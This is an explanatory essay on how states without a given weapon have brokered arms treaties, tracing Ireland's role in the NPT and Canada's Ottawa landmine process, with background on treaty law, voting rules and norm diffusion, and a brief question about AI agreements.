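# States without the technology as brokers of weapons and technology treaties

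## What is a non-possessor state, and what does it mean to broker a treaty?

Arms treaties are written agreements that limit the weapons states may build, keep or use. Governments that held the weapons wrote many of these treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles with each other. Other treaties began with governments that did not have the weapon, or that had a small stock and gave it up. Irish proposals of the late 1950s led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states and commits all parties to pursue disarmament. Canada led the talks behind the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Norway did the same for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. In 2017 a group of states without nuclear weapons negotiated the Treaty on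 the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Diplomats have since tried similar methods on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and on the most capable AI systems.

A possessor state holds the weapon or technology that a treaty would restrict, and a non-possessor state does not. A broker is a state that moves others towards an agreement by proposing, convening, drafting or mediating. Brokers need not be neutral, and some openly seek a total ban from the start.

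A broker's work consists of four jobs, and few states do all of them. Putting an issue on the agenda requires a seat in some forum and a proposal that other governments find hard to dismiss. Convening requires money, a venue and enough standing that invited ministers attend. Drafting requires technical knowledge, because a slightly imprecise definition can exempt the weapon the treaty is meant to cover. Mediating between rivals requires trust and a good sense of what each side could accept at home. In 1981, for example, the United States and Iran would not negotiate face to face, so Algeria carried proposals between them until they settled the hostage crisis.

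Small states seem to find it easier to help form a treaty's agenda than to influence the bargaining that follows. *Leadership and climate talks* (2013), a study of how climate change became a subject of negotiation, found that individual leaders had considerable scope to exert influence while the agenda was forming, and that small "green" states joined them towards the end of that stage. Ordinary bargaining among states then dominated the Kyoto Protocol negotiations. Skilled officials could still exert influence, but only by working with the important states.

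### Degrees of possession

Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no nuclear-armed alliance. Canada held anti-personnel mines and Norway held cluster munitions, so both were small possessors until they destroyed their stocks. South Africa, one of the states that steered the TPNW, had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. Some brokers also rely on an ally's weapons. Canada and Norway belong to NATO, which relies partly on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and neither has joined the TPNW. Such a government has no warheads to give up, but it could lose the protection of its ally's weapons under a ban.

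These differences affect how seriously possessors take a broker. *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance* (Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme from climate politics that sorts states by what they do at home and what they urge abroad. A state that urges much but does little is a "symbolic leader", while one that does much of both is a "pusher", and its record at home makes its appeals more credible. If the scheme is applied to weapons, a state like Canada or Norway, which could destroy a stock before asking others to do so, would have an advantage over a state with nothing to destroy, which can only promise never to acquire the weapon. That promise concedes little unless the state has the industry to build the weapon.

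The definition is harder to apply to AI than to mines or warheads, because companies hold most of the technology and governments have varying degrees of control over those companies.

### How states make a treaty

States set out the rules for making treaties in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. Its history is an example of the usual steps.

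Talks need a mandate, which is a decision to hold them that sets their subject and the body where they will take place. In December 1966 the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, resolved to call a conference on the law of treaties. A year later it accepted Austria's invitation to hold the conference in Vienna. Delegates also need a text to work on, and for this conference the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had prepared draft articles. The conference met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969.

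The conference adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969, and it opened for signature the following day. Adoption is the formal act that settles the form and content of a treaty's text, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), and it commits nobody to obey the treaty. Signature normally commits a state to little as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes a signature subject to ratification as a sign that the state is willing to continue the process. The signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, though under the Vienna Convention it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

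Ratification is the step by which a signatory agrees to be bound. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval from its parliament and pass any laws it needs. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

The treaty then enters into force on the terms set out in its text, most often after a fixed number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention required 35, followed by a thirty-day wait, and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. Negotiators can also require ratification by particular states, which can give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, names 44 states that must all ratify it. Several have not, so the treaty has never entered into force.

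Article 34 is probably the most important provision in the Vienna Convention for any broker without the weapon. It provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may still come to bind outside states if it becomes customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. Otherwise, a state that owns a weapon and stays outside the treaty remains free to keep it, however many other states ban it.

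### Who can block a text

A possessor's power over the wording depends on the decision rule. In a consensus forum, any member can block a decision by formally objecting. At a treaty conference, the Vienna Convention sets a default of two-thirds of the states present and voting, although states may choose a different rule by the same majority. In the General Assembly, Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security, and a simple majority for other questions. The Assembly's committees, where disarmament resolutions start, decide by simple majority.

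Suppose 150 governments attend a meeting, and 70 vote for a text, 50 vote against and 30 abstain. Under the Assembly's rules abstainers do not count as voting, so the text has 70 votes out of 120, or 58 per cent, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. If ten opponents vote for it instead, it has 80 votes out of 120 and also passes under the two-thirds rule. Under consensus it fails both times, and would fail even with 149 governments in favour and one opposed.

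Voting therefore helps a broker with many friends and no weapons get a text adopted over possessors' objections, but under Article 34 a possessor that loses the vote can still stay outside the treaty and avoid its obligations. Possessors are more likely to accept a treaty adopted by consensus, but consensus also lets them block any provision they would find very burdensome.

The most important consensus forum for the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members meet in Geneva. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, and the restrictions are in its protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, and states accept each one separately. The original protocols dealt with fragments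 that X-rays cannot detect, with mines and booby-traps, and with incendiary weapons. Members added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on unexploded remnants of war in 2003. The best reason to negotiate in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all belong to it, although the consensus rule also lets any of them block a decision.

A broker that gives up on a consensus forum may start a standalone process, in which states that accept a stated aim negotiate outside that forum. A small set of governments, called the core group, usually plans and steers the talks.

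### Leading without military power

Political scientists have tried to explain how a weak state can lead stronger ones. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Oran Young (1991) distinguished structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership in the bargaining that creates international institutions. Structural leadership rests on material resources such as armed force, money or access to a large market. Entrepreneurial leadership is skill in finding a deal that leaves every party better off and brokering the compromises needed to reach it. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas, including an account of the problem and of which solutions might work. Young also considered charismatic leadership but left it out because he saw no evidence that it plays a significant role in such bargaining.

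Young was writing about individuals, mostly people acting on behalf of states. Leaders, he wrote in a phrase quoted by Liefferink and colleagues, try to "solve or circumvent the collective action problems" that hinder joint gains. A collective action problem arises when everyone would benefit from a deal but each party has a reason to hold back, such as fear that others will cheat.

Agenda-setting and drafting rely mostly on intellectual leadership, and convening and mediating rely mostly on entrepreneurial leadership, so a non-possessor can in principle do all four jobs. It is weaker in structural power, which includes more than military strength. Liefferink and colleagues point out that a state's share of the problem is also a form of structural power. A climate agreement is unlikely to work for long without the United States and China because they emit the most. Similarly, a government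 with thousands of warheads has power over any nuclear treaty because it can stay out.

Diplomacy can still make a difference within those limits. Liefferink and colleagues contrast Denmark, which was relatively ineffective as host of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, with France, whose preparation of the 2015 Paris Agreement they call highly effective. The comparison is suggestive at best, because American and Chinese climate policy also changed between the two meetings.

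### How a norm spreads

Even if a treaty cannot bind a possessor that does not join, it may change what other governments think of the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the standard account of how this happens. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and argue that a successful norm passes through three stages.

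A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who name a problem and persuade governments to care about it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention so that armies would stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which other governments join quickly, often without any pressure at home, because they want to conform, look legitimate and be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, as with the protection of medics in war, which few governments debate today.

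Finnemore and Sikkink observe that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. Votes for women took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, then about a third of the total. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban reached 60 states in May 1997, again about a third. That December, 122 states signed the treaty by the usual count. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 "ratified" it then, but nearly all of these only signed that month, and most ratified later. The one-third figure is a pattern in past cases. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and acknowledge that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

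They also argue that some states matter more than others to a norm's success. A state is "critical" if the norm's practical goal suffers without its support, and they say that a state which neither produced nor used landmines would not have been critical to the ban. Britain and France, both producers, probably were, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A government can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa's was under Nelson Mandela. Not every state has to agree, since the norm spread even though the United States refused to join. On this account, a non-possessor can start a norm and help increase the number of states that support it, but at some point it has to win over some of the states that have the weapon.

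States that hold out face stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from using or keeping a weapon that most states have condemned. Stigma is hard to measure, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for it in what governments feel obliged to explain. American officials took care to justify keeping mines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do if nobody thought mines were wrong. This is evidence that the norm existed, but not that anyone removed a mine, and Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately keep the two questions separate.

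Scholars disagree about which weapons attract stigma. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink hold that norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short, as with landmines. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, objects that gas is no more terrible than other weapons that states never banned. If he is right, campaigners have to build the stigma themselves, for instance by linking a new weapon to one that people already condemn, as gas was linked to poison.

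A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Most states have none. Can a state without one broker an agreement on these models using the knowledge and diplomacy that other non-possessors relied on, or does it need its own laboratory before the possessors will listen?

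## How did Ireland start the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and who finished it?

Frank Aiken, Ireland's Minister for External Affairs, first called publicly for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons on 19 September 1958, in his *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly* (1958). He said complete nuclear disarmament was out of reach for the time being, partly because there was no technical means of checking that a state had destroyed all its weapons. In the meantime, he wanted to freeze the number of states that had them. The members of what he called the nuclear club (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, although France had not yet tested a bomb) would promise not to supply nuclear weapons to anyone else. The Assembly would then ask all other states not to make or acquire them. Later, those states would sign a convention that also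 required them to accept UN supervision of their civil nuclear programmes.

Aiken admitted that this asked more of large non-nuclear states than of small ones such as Ireland, which had no nuclear industry.

### The failed draft of 1958

A month later Aiken submitted two texts to the First Committee, the Assembly committee that handles disarmament. One was a draft resolution that would set up a commission to study the spread of nuclear weapons. The other amended an American-backed resolution on suspending nuclear tests. The amendments urged the states negotiating about tests not to supply nuclear weapons to others, and urged all other states not to start making them, while the talks and any suspension lasted.

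He defended both in a speech that his department issued as a *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958). He argued that the existing nuclear powers had large cities to lose and rivals that could retaliate. As the technology became cheaper, it would reach small states with bitter local quarrels, and eventually revolutionary groups. A single old-fashioned bomb in a local war could then draw in the great powers.

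Aiken also answered four objections. He expected some governments to complain that the plan created two classes of state, and replied that giving up a weapon voluntarily was no more a loss of sovereignty than signing any other treaty. He told those who feared for their alliances that no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to give an ally control of its weapons. He argued that a halt to testing would not make the plan unnecessary, because a capable state could build bombs without testing them or get them from a friendly state. He conceded most on the last objection, that nobody could detect a secret transfer, but replied that a government handing over such weapons would lose some of its own power and would be exposed if the ally ever used them.

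American officials were not persuaded. In a telegram of 24 October, the State Department (1958) told its UN delegation to say that the United States shared Ireland's aims but could not accept obligations that nobody could verify, or separate this issue from the rest of disarmament. It also gave the delegates a reason they could not use in public. In December 1957, NATO leaders had decided to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The United States did not regard this as a transfer, because it kept custody of the warheads as its law required, but it expected critics to call it one. This arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, was the main obstacle to a treaty for the next eight years.

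Aiken eventually asked the committee to vote on a single paragraph, which recognised that more nuclear states would mean more tension and less chance of disarmament. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned countries abstained, according to historian Mervyn O'Driscoll's Wilson Center essay *The Aiken Factor*. Aiken then withdrew the rest of the resolution. Officially, this was because he did not insist on any particular method and governments had not had time to study the idea, an explanation that Ireland's UN ambassador Frederick Boland repeated in *The Prevention of the Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1959).

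In a private *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Con Cremin* (1958), the ambassador wrote more bluntly that Aiken had mistaken politeness for commitments and had wanted a vote until the very last minute, even though probably the entire Western camp would have opposed him. Withdrawing the text spared the Western delegations the embarrassment of voting against it and earned Aiken goodwill. Ireland was also working with a very small staff. Boland complained that the delegation's only experienced shorthand typist was too busy answering telephones at its office to take dictation at the UN.

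That November, Henry Cabot Lodge, head of the American delegation, acknowledged that the idea itself had "great appeal" and that the United States and its allies would struggle to oppose it publicly (O'Driscoll, 2025, *A real bell ringer in international politics*).

### Three resolutions, 1959 to 1961

Ireland put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again in 1959. The first redraft met the same American resistance, and the State Department added a new objection. It told Irish diplomats that their text wrongly treated the two superpowers as being in the same position, because American public opinion would press Washington to heed an Assembly resolution and nothing comparable would press Moscow.

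Aiken then proposed a weaker text, which became Resolution 1380. It suggested only that a new ten-nation disarmament committee consider an agreement, subject to inspection, under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make any. The State Department (1959) decided to vote for it because it only referred the question to a competent body, and because accepting it might prevent something worse. The word "control" also helped, because American warheads in Europe stayed under American control and so the agreement would not affect them.

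The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959) records the Bulgarian delegate's complaint that the Irish draft would still let a state put its weapons on an ally's territory as long as it kept control of them. The Soviet delegate said the draft gave such deployments tacit approval. France objected instead to a monopoly whose members could go on building weapons, and it tested its own first bomb three months later. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 November by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959). The Soviet bloc and France were among those that abstained.

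In 1960 Aiken asked for action as well as study. Resolution 1576 called on nuclear powers not to hand over control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, as a temporary and voluntary measure until states negotiated a permanent agreement. It also called on other states not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco co-sponsored it. This time the Soviet bloc voted in favour and the United States abstained. The State Department (1960) accepted that the word "control", read strictly, left room for nuclear sharing, but it considered the distinction artificial and did not want "implied moral commitments" that might limit NATO later.

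That worry had some basis. Hansard (1959) records that the Labour member Denis Healey had asked in the House of Commons whether Britain's vote for the previous resolution meant that it would never support giving other countries control of warheads. Britain still planned to vote yes again in 1960, but then told the State Department that it would abstain, largely to avoid a visible split in NATO (State Department, 1960). The resolution passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960).

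Aiken also faced opposition at home. According to the Wilson Center essay, opposition members of parliament said that a tiny country should not lecture great powers and would only lose American friends by doing so. The new prime minister, Seán Lemass, took the unusual step of defending him in a parliamentary debate in July 1959. In January 1961 the deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, attacked the plan from inside the cabinet, raising objections about sovereignty and inequality that later critics of the NPT would repeat. Aiken continued with the plan while he waited for a new American president.

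John F. Kennedy's administration was more willing to negotiate. The new Irish draft dropped the words "temporary" and "voluntary" and called for an international agreement. Under the draft, non-nuclear states would also promise not to "accept" nuclear weapons, so the NATO allies had to decide whether hosting American warheads would break that promise.

The NATO allies argued about the Irish text in the NATO Council on 25 October 1961. According to a telegram to the State Department (1961), the American representative suggested that the allies vote for the text and agree among themselves that it permitted the existing stockpile and any future joint NATO force. Belgium, the Netherlands and NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, refused to support a moral commitment with a private reservation attached. Most members would accept the text if Ireland inserted "control of" after "accept", and Britain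 agreed to ask Ireland to do so. Denmark, Norway and Canada could accept the text with or without the change.

Seán Ronan, the Irish official who handled these talks in New York, told an American diplomat on 13 November that the draft now said "possession" instead of "control". The diplomat warned him that this would cause difficulties, the US mission informed the State Department (1961). The final text returned to "control", with non-nuclear states undertaking not to manufacture nuclear weapons or otherwise acquire control of them.

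The *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (1961) describes how the Irish, in deference to the Soviet Union, moved the mention of inspection from the operative part of the resolution to its preamble, where it committed states to less. They also left out a clause naming the body that would negotiate the treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed on one. When El Salvador proposed a small improvement to the wording, Aiken said he would have liked to accept it but would not alter a text he had already shown to other delegations.

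France still intended to abstain. The Irish suggested adopting the resolution by acclamation, which requires no vote, and the French reluctantly agreed. Peru's delegate proposed this, nobody objected, and the Assembly adopted Resolution 1665 the same way on 4 December 1961.

A Swedish resolution adopted on the same day suggests how much the word "control" mattered. It called for an inquiry into whether non-nuclear states would promise not to make nuclear weapons or host another country's. Ireland declined to co-sponsor it because it did not feel able to ask states to refuse an ally's weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it in committee, but the Assembly adopted it by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. O'Driscoll's essay attributes the inquiry to Resolution 1665, but the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1961) places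 it in the Swedish text.

### The superpowers' drafts

Detailed talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Ireland was not a member and did not try to influence the details. According to a cabinet memorandum of November 1964, which the Wilson Center essay summarises, Ireland left these to the committee and the nuclear powers because of their knowledge of nuclear energy and interests in it.

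Not much happened until 1965. Washington was promoting the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members would own and crew together. Moscow saw it as a way for West Germany to get access to the bomb. The American draft treaty of August 1965 prohibited giving a non-nuclear state national control of nuclear weapons, but allowed a joint force if an existing nuclear power kept a veto over its use. The Soviet draft, a month later, also prohibited transfers through groups of states and barred non-nuclear states from any share in the ownership, control or use of the weapons.

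The Johnson administration let the fleet proposal lapse, and by the end of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had largely settled the transfer clause in private. They submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee on 24 August 1967, leaving the inspection article blank because they had not yet agreed on it. After further changes, the Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July.

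The core of the treaty is recognisably the Irish bargain, but much tighter:

| | Resolution 1665 (1961) | NPT (1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer by nuclear states | No giving up control of weapons to states without them | Article I: no transfer of weapons, or of control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly |
| Help from nuclear states | No passing on of information needed to make the weapons | Article I: no assistance, encouragement or inducement to make or acquire them |
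| Duties of non-nuclear states | No making weapons or acquiring control of them | Article II: no receiving, making or acquiring weapons or control over them, and no seeking help to make them |
| Inspection | Mentioned in the preamble | Article III: compulsory for non-nuclear states only |

The phrase "any recipient" mattered most to Moscow, because it ruled out transfers to alliances as well as states. Neither text prohibits a nuclear power from stationing weapons on an ally's soil under its own control. American officials told the allies that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited and therefore did not affect NATO's stockpile, and they let the Soviets know of this reading. It was close to the private understanding the United States had proposed to NATO in 1961, except that Moscow now knew about it.

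### What other non-possessors added

Articles I to III placed heavy obligations on states without nuclear weapons and very light ones on states with them. In November 1965 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had drafted. It called for a treaty without loopholes and with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The identical drafts of August 1967 did not provide that balance, and they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

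Mexico did the most to change this. In September 1967 its delegate, Alfonso García Robles, proposed that the nuclear powers commit to negotiating in good faith on a list of specific measures, including an end to all nuclear tests and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. The superpowers accepted the duty to negotiate but left out the list. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The words "at an early date" came from Sweden. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the article to the "fear" of non-nuclear states "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", in the words of American documents from the time. Burr also finds that the superpowers backed Mexico's proposals to win these states' support.

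Mexico also strengthened Article IV. The 1967 draft already recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Mexican amendment added a duty on states with the technology to help others develop it. This gave non-nuclear states a material reason to join, but it also somewhat undermined the treaty's main purpose. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials warned near the end of the talks that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons.

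These additions left the NPT with two purposes that are hard to reconcile. Nuclear Policy 101's lecture on the treaty (2021) distinguishes the fear that the spread of weapons would start wars from the fear of the superpowers' own arms race. It argues that the usual description of three equal pillars (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use) hides the conflict between them. Aiken had seen stopping the spread of weapons as a step towards ending the arms race. India, which never joined the NPT, disagreed as early as 1961. Its delegate supported the Irish resolution but complained that it did not go far enough, and said that India's vote did not mean it accepted that existing nuclear powers could go on making weapons.

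### Did Ireland cause the treaty?

O'Driscoll (2023), in *Ireland*, calls Aiken the "central architect" of the first multilateral initiative against proliferation and Resolution 1665 the direct antecedent of the NPT. He stresses that Aiken's most stubborn opponents were his ideological friends in Washington and NATO, and that Aiken had to convince them the idea served their own interests. The declassified telegrams support much of this. American officials opposed the proposal in 1958 and responded to Irish drafts word by word over the next three years. Aiken's first speech contains the terms of the bargain, in which one side does not transfer nuclear weapons and the other does not acquire them.

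Some of the larger claims about Ireland's role are weaker. India's delegate pointed out in 1961 that his country had raised the wider spread of nuclear weapons in the Disarmament Commission in 1956, and the French delegate said in 1959 that a UN subcommittee had studied transfers at length in 1957. The Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* describes Resolution 1665 as the first time the superpowers voted the same way on arms control at the UN. But the General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, and both superpowers had already supported a unanimous resolution on general disarmament in 1959.

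The opposing view is that the superpowers wrote the treaty because it suited them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this case in *Collusion and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which treats the treaty as something like a cartel. Each superpower could lose influence if more states had the bomb, but neither wanted to restrain its own allies unless the other did too, so they agreed to do it together and to put pressure on states that resisted. On this view, the agreement between the superpowers matters much more than any bargain between states with and without the weapon.

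The timing supports Coe and Vaynman. Both superpowers supported Resolution 1665 in 1961, but serious drafting began only in 1965, after China had tested a bomb in October 1964 and an advisory committee had urged President Johnson to give non-proliferation a much higher priority. The breakthrough came when Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, a decision Ireland had no means of bringing about. The transfer clause also changed little for the United States, since its own law already barred it from giving others custody of its weapons.

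Collusion explains the earlier years less well. The superpowers voted on opposite sides of the Irish texts in 1958, 1959 and 1960, when each seems to have judged them mainly by their effect on NATO. Ronan thought his chances improved in 1961 because both governments had mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their own disarmament programmes. Aiken's three years of campaigning may have influenced them, or each may have made its own calculation, and the telegrams do not show which. Nearly all of the telegrams are Irish or American. Soviet records would be better evidence of why Moscow supported the text in 1961 and compromised in 1966.

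Without Aiken, Washington and Moscow would probably still have wanted a treaty by the late 1960s, given China's test and Soviet fears about West Germany. It is less certain that they would have had a formula both had accepted in principle, or an Assembly that had asked for a treaty three times with no votes against. Aiken does not seem to have overrated his part. According to the Wilson Center essay, in 1968 he opposed delaying the treaty to improve its finer points, because the agreement between the two superpowers mattered most. On 1 July he was the first minister to sign it in Moscow.

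## How did Canada obtain a landmine ban when consensus talks failed?

Canada and its partners took a total ban on anti-personnel mines from first appeal to signature in fourteen months. They let the United States leave the talks rather than weaken the text, whereas Ireland had spent three years rewording its resolution until the United States could accept it.

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them, trips a wire or comes close, and many stay live long after a war ends. When Canada made its appeal in October 1996, the usual estimate was that 110 million mines were in the ground, killing or injuring about 26,000 people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*.

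### The protocol of May 1996

The CCW's members finished revising their protocol on mines on 3 May 1996. The new version applied to civil wars as well as wars between states and would eventually rule out most use of "dumb" mines, which stay live until someone triggers or clears them. It barely limited "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Maslen and Herby (1998) note in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that more than 40 states already favoured a total ban. Yet Wurst reports in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* that only four backed wording for one at the conference. The others presumably held back because it had no chance under the consensus rule.

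The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for a mine that killed people. Britain had already relabelled one of its models a "runway denial mine".

Religion News Service (1996) reported that the Red Cross's vice-president called the new rules "woefully inadequate", while the head of the American delegation called them "an important first step". As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of pro-ban states later that year.

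### Canada's own stock

A year earlier, Canada had not supported a ban even as a long-term goal. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins, 1998) uses accounts by officials and campaigners to explain the change. In 1995 the foreign minister, André Ouellet, wanted to destroy the country's mines, but the defence minister, David Collenette, would not agree. Ouellet then said publicly that, in his personal view, mines should be illegal everywhere. Robert Lawson, an official in his department, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaign groups, which flooded Ouellet's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy. It also helped that a report by the UN Secretary-General wrongly listed Canada among the states that had suspended mine exports. Ouellet urged Collenette to bring policy into line with the report.

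In January 1996 the government suspended the production, export and use of mines. Mines Action Canada complained that this left the stockpile intact and allowed the army to use mines if it needed them.

Canada stopped exporting mines in 1987 and made its own mine, the "Elsie", until 1992, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019). It destroyed about two-thirds of its stock in 1996 and planned to keep the rest until there was a global ban, according to the G7 Information Centre's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons (Land Mines)*. But Prime Minister Jean Chrétien and Jody Williams, coordinator of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, blew up the last operational mines on 3 November 1997, a month before the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention was signed (the Prime Minister's Office's *Canada Destroys Remaining Landmine Stocks* (1997)). Canada reported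 to the convention's other members that it had destroyed 92,551 mines in all. It kept a small number to train soldiers in clearing them.

Canada had not laid mines in combat since the Korean War, and the Los Angeles Times judged that a treaty carried little political or military risk for it. But Canada could at least ask other governments to do what it was already doing.

### An invitation with a deadline

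Fifty states, including the United States, Britain and France, took full part in the conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Another 24, including Russia, India and Pakistan, sent observers, while China stayed away. The participants promised to seek a binding ban as early as possible but could not agree on a date, and the United States opposed setting one.

Lloyd Axworthy, who had succeeded Ouellet as foreign minister, then used his closing speech to invite every government back to Ottawa to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. He had not warned the delegates. In Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Protection from Landmines and Non Violence*, Williams recalls that even the governments most in favour of a ban were horrified, while the campaigners stood up and cheered. The president of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General both endorsed the plan at once.

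Canada's approach was a gamble because only about 50 governments had publicly supported a total ban, and all five permanent members of the Security Council opposed negotiating one in this way, according to Collins. But the delegates had just signed a declaration in favour of a ban, so refusing to negotiate would have been awkward.

The Canadian government told parliament the following month that the date would keep up the momentum behind a ban (openparliament.ca (1996)). The deadline also made it harder to move the issue to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate consensus forum in Geneva with 61 members at the time, where the Clinton administration wanted to negotiate. The conference's 1997 session ended on 10 September and the next began in January, so it could not start work on mines until after the signing in Ottawa. Washington therefore had to decide by the end of August whether to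 join talks it had not wanted.

### Austria's drafts

A core group of states planned the next steps. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* lists Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland among its early members. In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to negotiate a ban as soon as possible. The United States sponsored that resolution, which did not specify where the talks should take place.

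Austria had already sent a complete draft treaty to other governments through its embassies in November. The draft borrowed from the CCW talks and from the 1992 convention banning chemical weapons. This meant delegates could argue about particular clauses from their first meeting, which 111 governments attended in Vienna in February 1997.

The first draft kept the word "primarily", and opinion in Vienna was about evenly divided on it. The Red Cross and the campaigners pressed to have it removed. Some governments had a reasonable motive for retaining it, because they wanted to be sure they could keep anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. Austria's second draft removed the word and explicitly exempted those mines.

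Other changes made the treaty easier to join. Countries with many mines said they could not clear them in five years, and feared they would breach the treaty through no fault of their own. The Red Cross proposed keeping a fixed deadline but letting such countries apply for more time.

| | First draft, November 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Final text, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the mine | "Primarily" designed to be exploded by a person | "Primarily" removed; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices exempt | As in the second draft |
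| Destroying stocks | 1 year, with a possible extra year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Clearing laid mines | 5 years, with a possible extra 2 | 10 years for minefields; no deadline elsewhere | 10 years for all mined areas, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |

Verification was harder to settle. Germany hosted a meeting of 121 countries on it in Bonn in April and argued for inspections like those in other arms treaties. Mexico was firmly opposed. The Red Cross and several governments thought a clear rule mattered more than a means of catching every violation. As Wurst explains their reasoning, a few hundred hidden mines would do little to undo a treaty meant to end a humanitarian crisis, whereas a single secret nuclear test would badly damage a test ban. The third draft no longer contained the terms "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection". The final treaty requires annual reports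 and lets a majority of members send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect.

More than 150 states came to Brussels in June, and 97 signed a declaration that sent the Austrian text to a final conference in Oslo. The signatories included 13 of NATO's 16 members and the main European mine producers. Britain's new Labour government had dropped its predecessor's heavily qualified policy a month earlier.

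### The rules at Oslo

Norway convened the last round of talks on 1 September 1997 and drafted the rules of procedure. Only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could take part fully and vote, while others could observe. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority would decide. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counts 90 participants and 32 observers.

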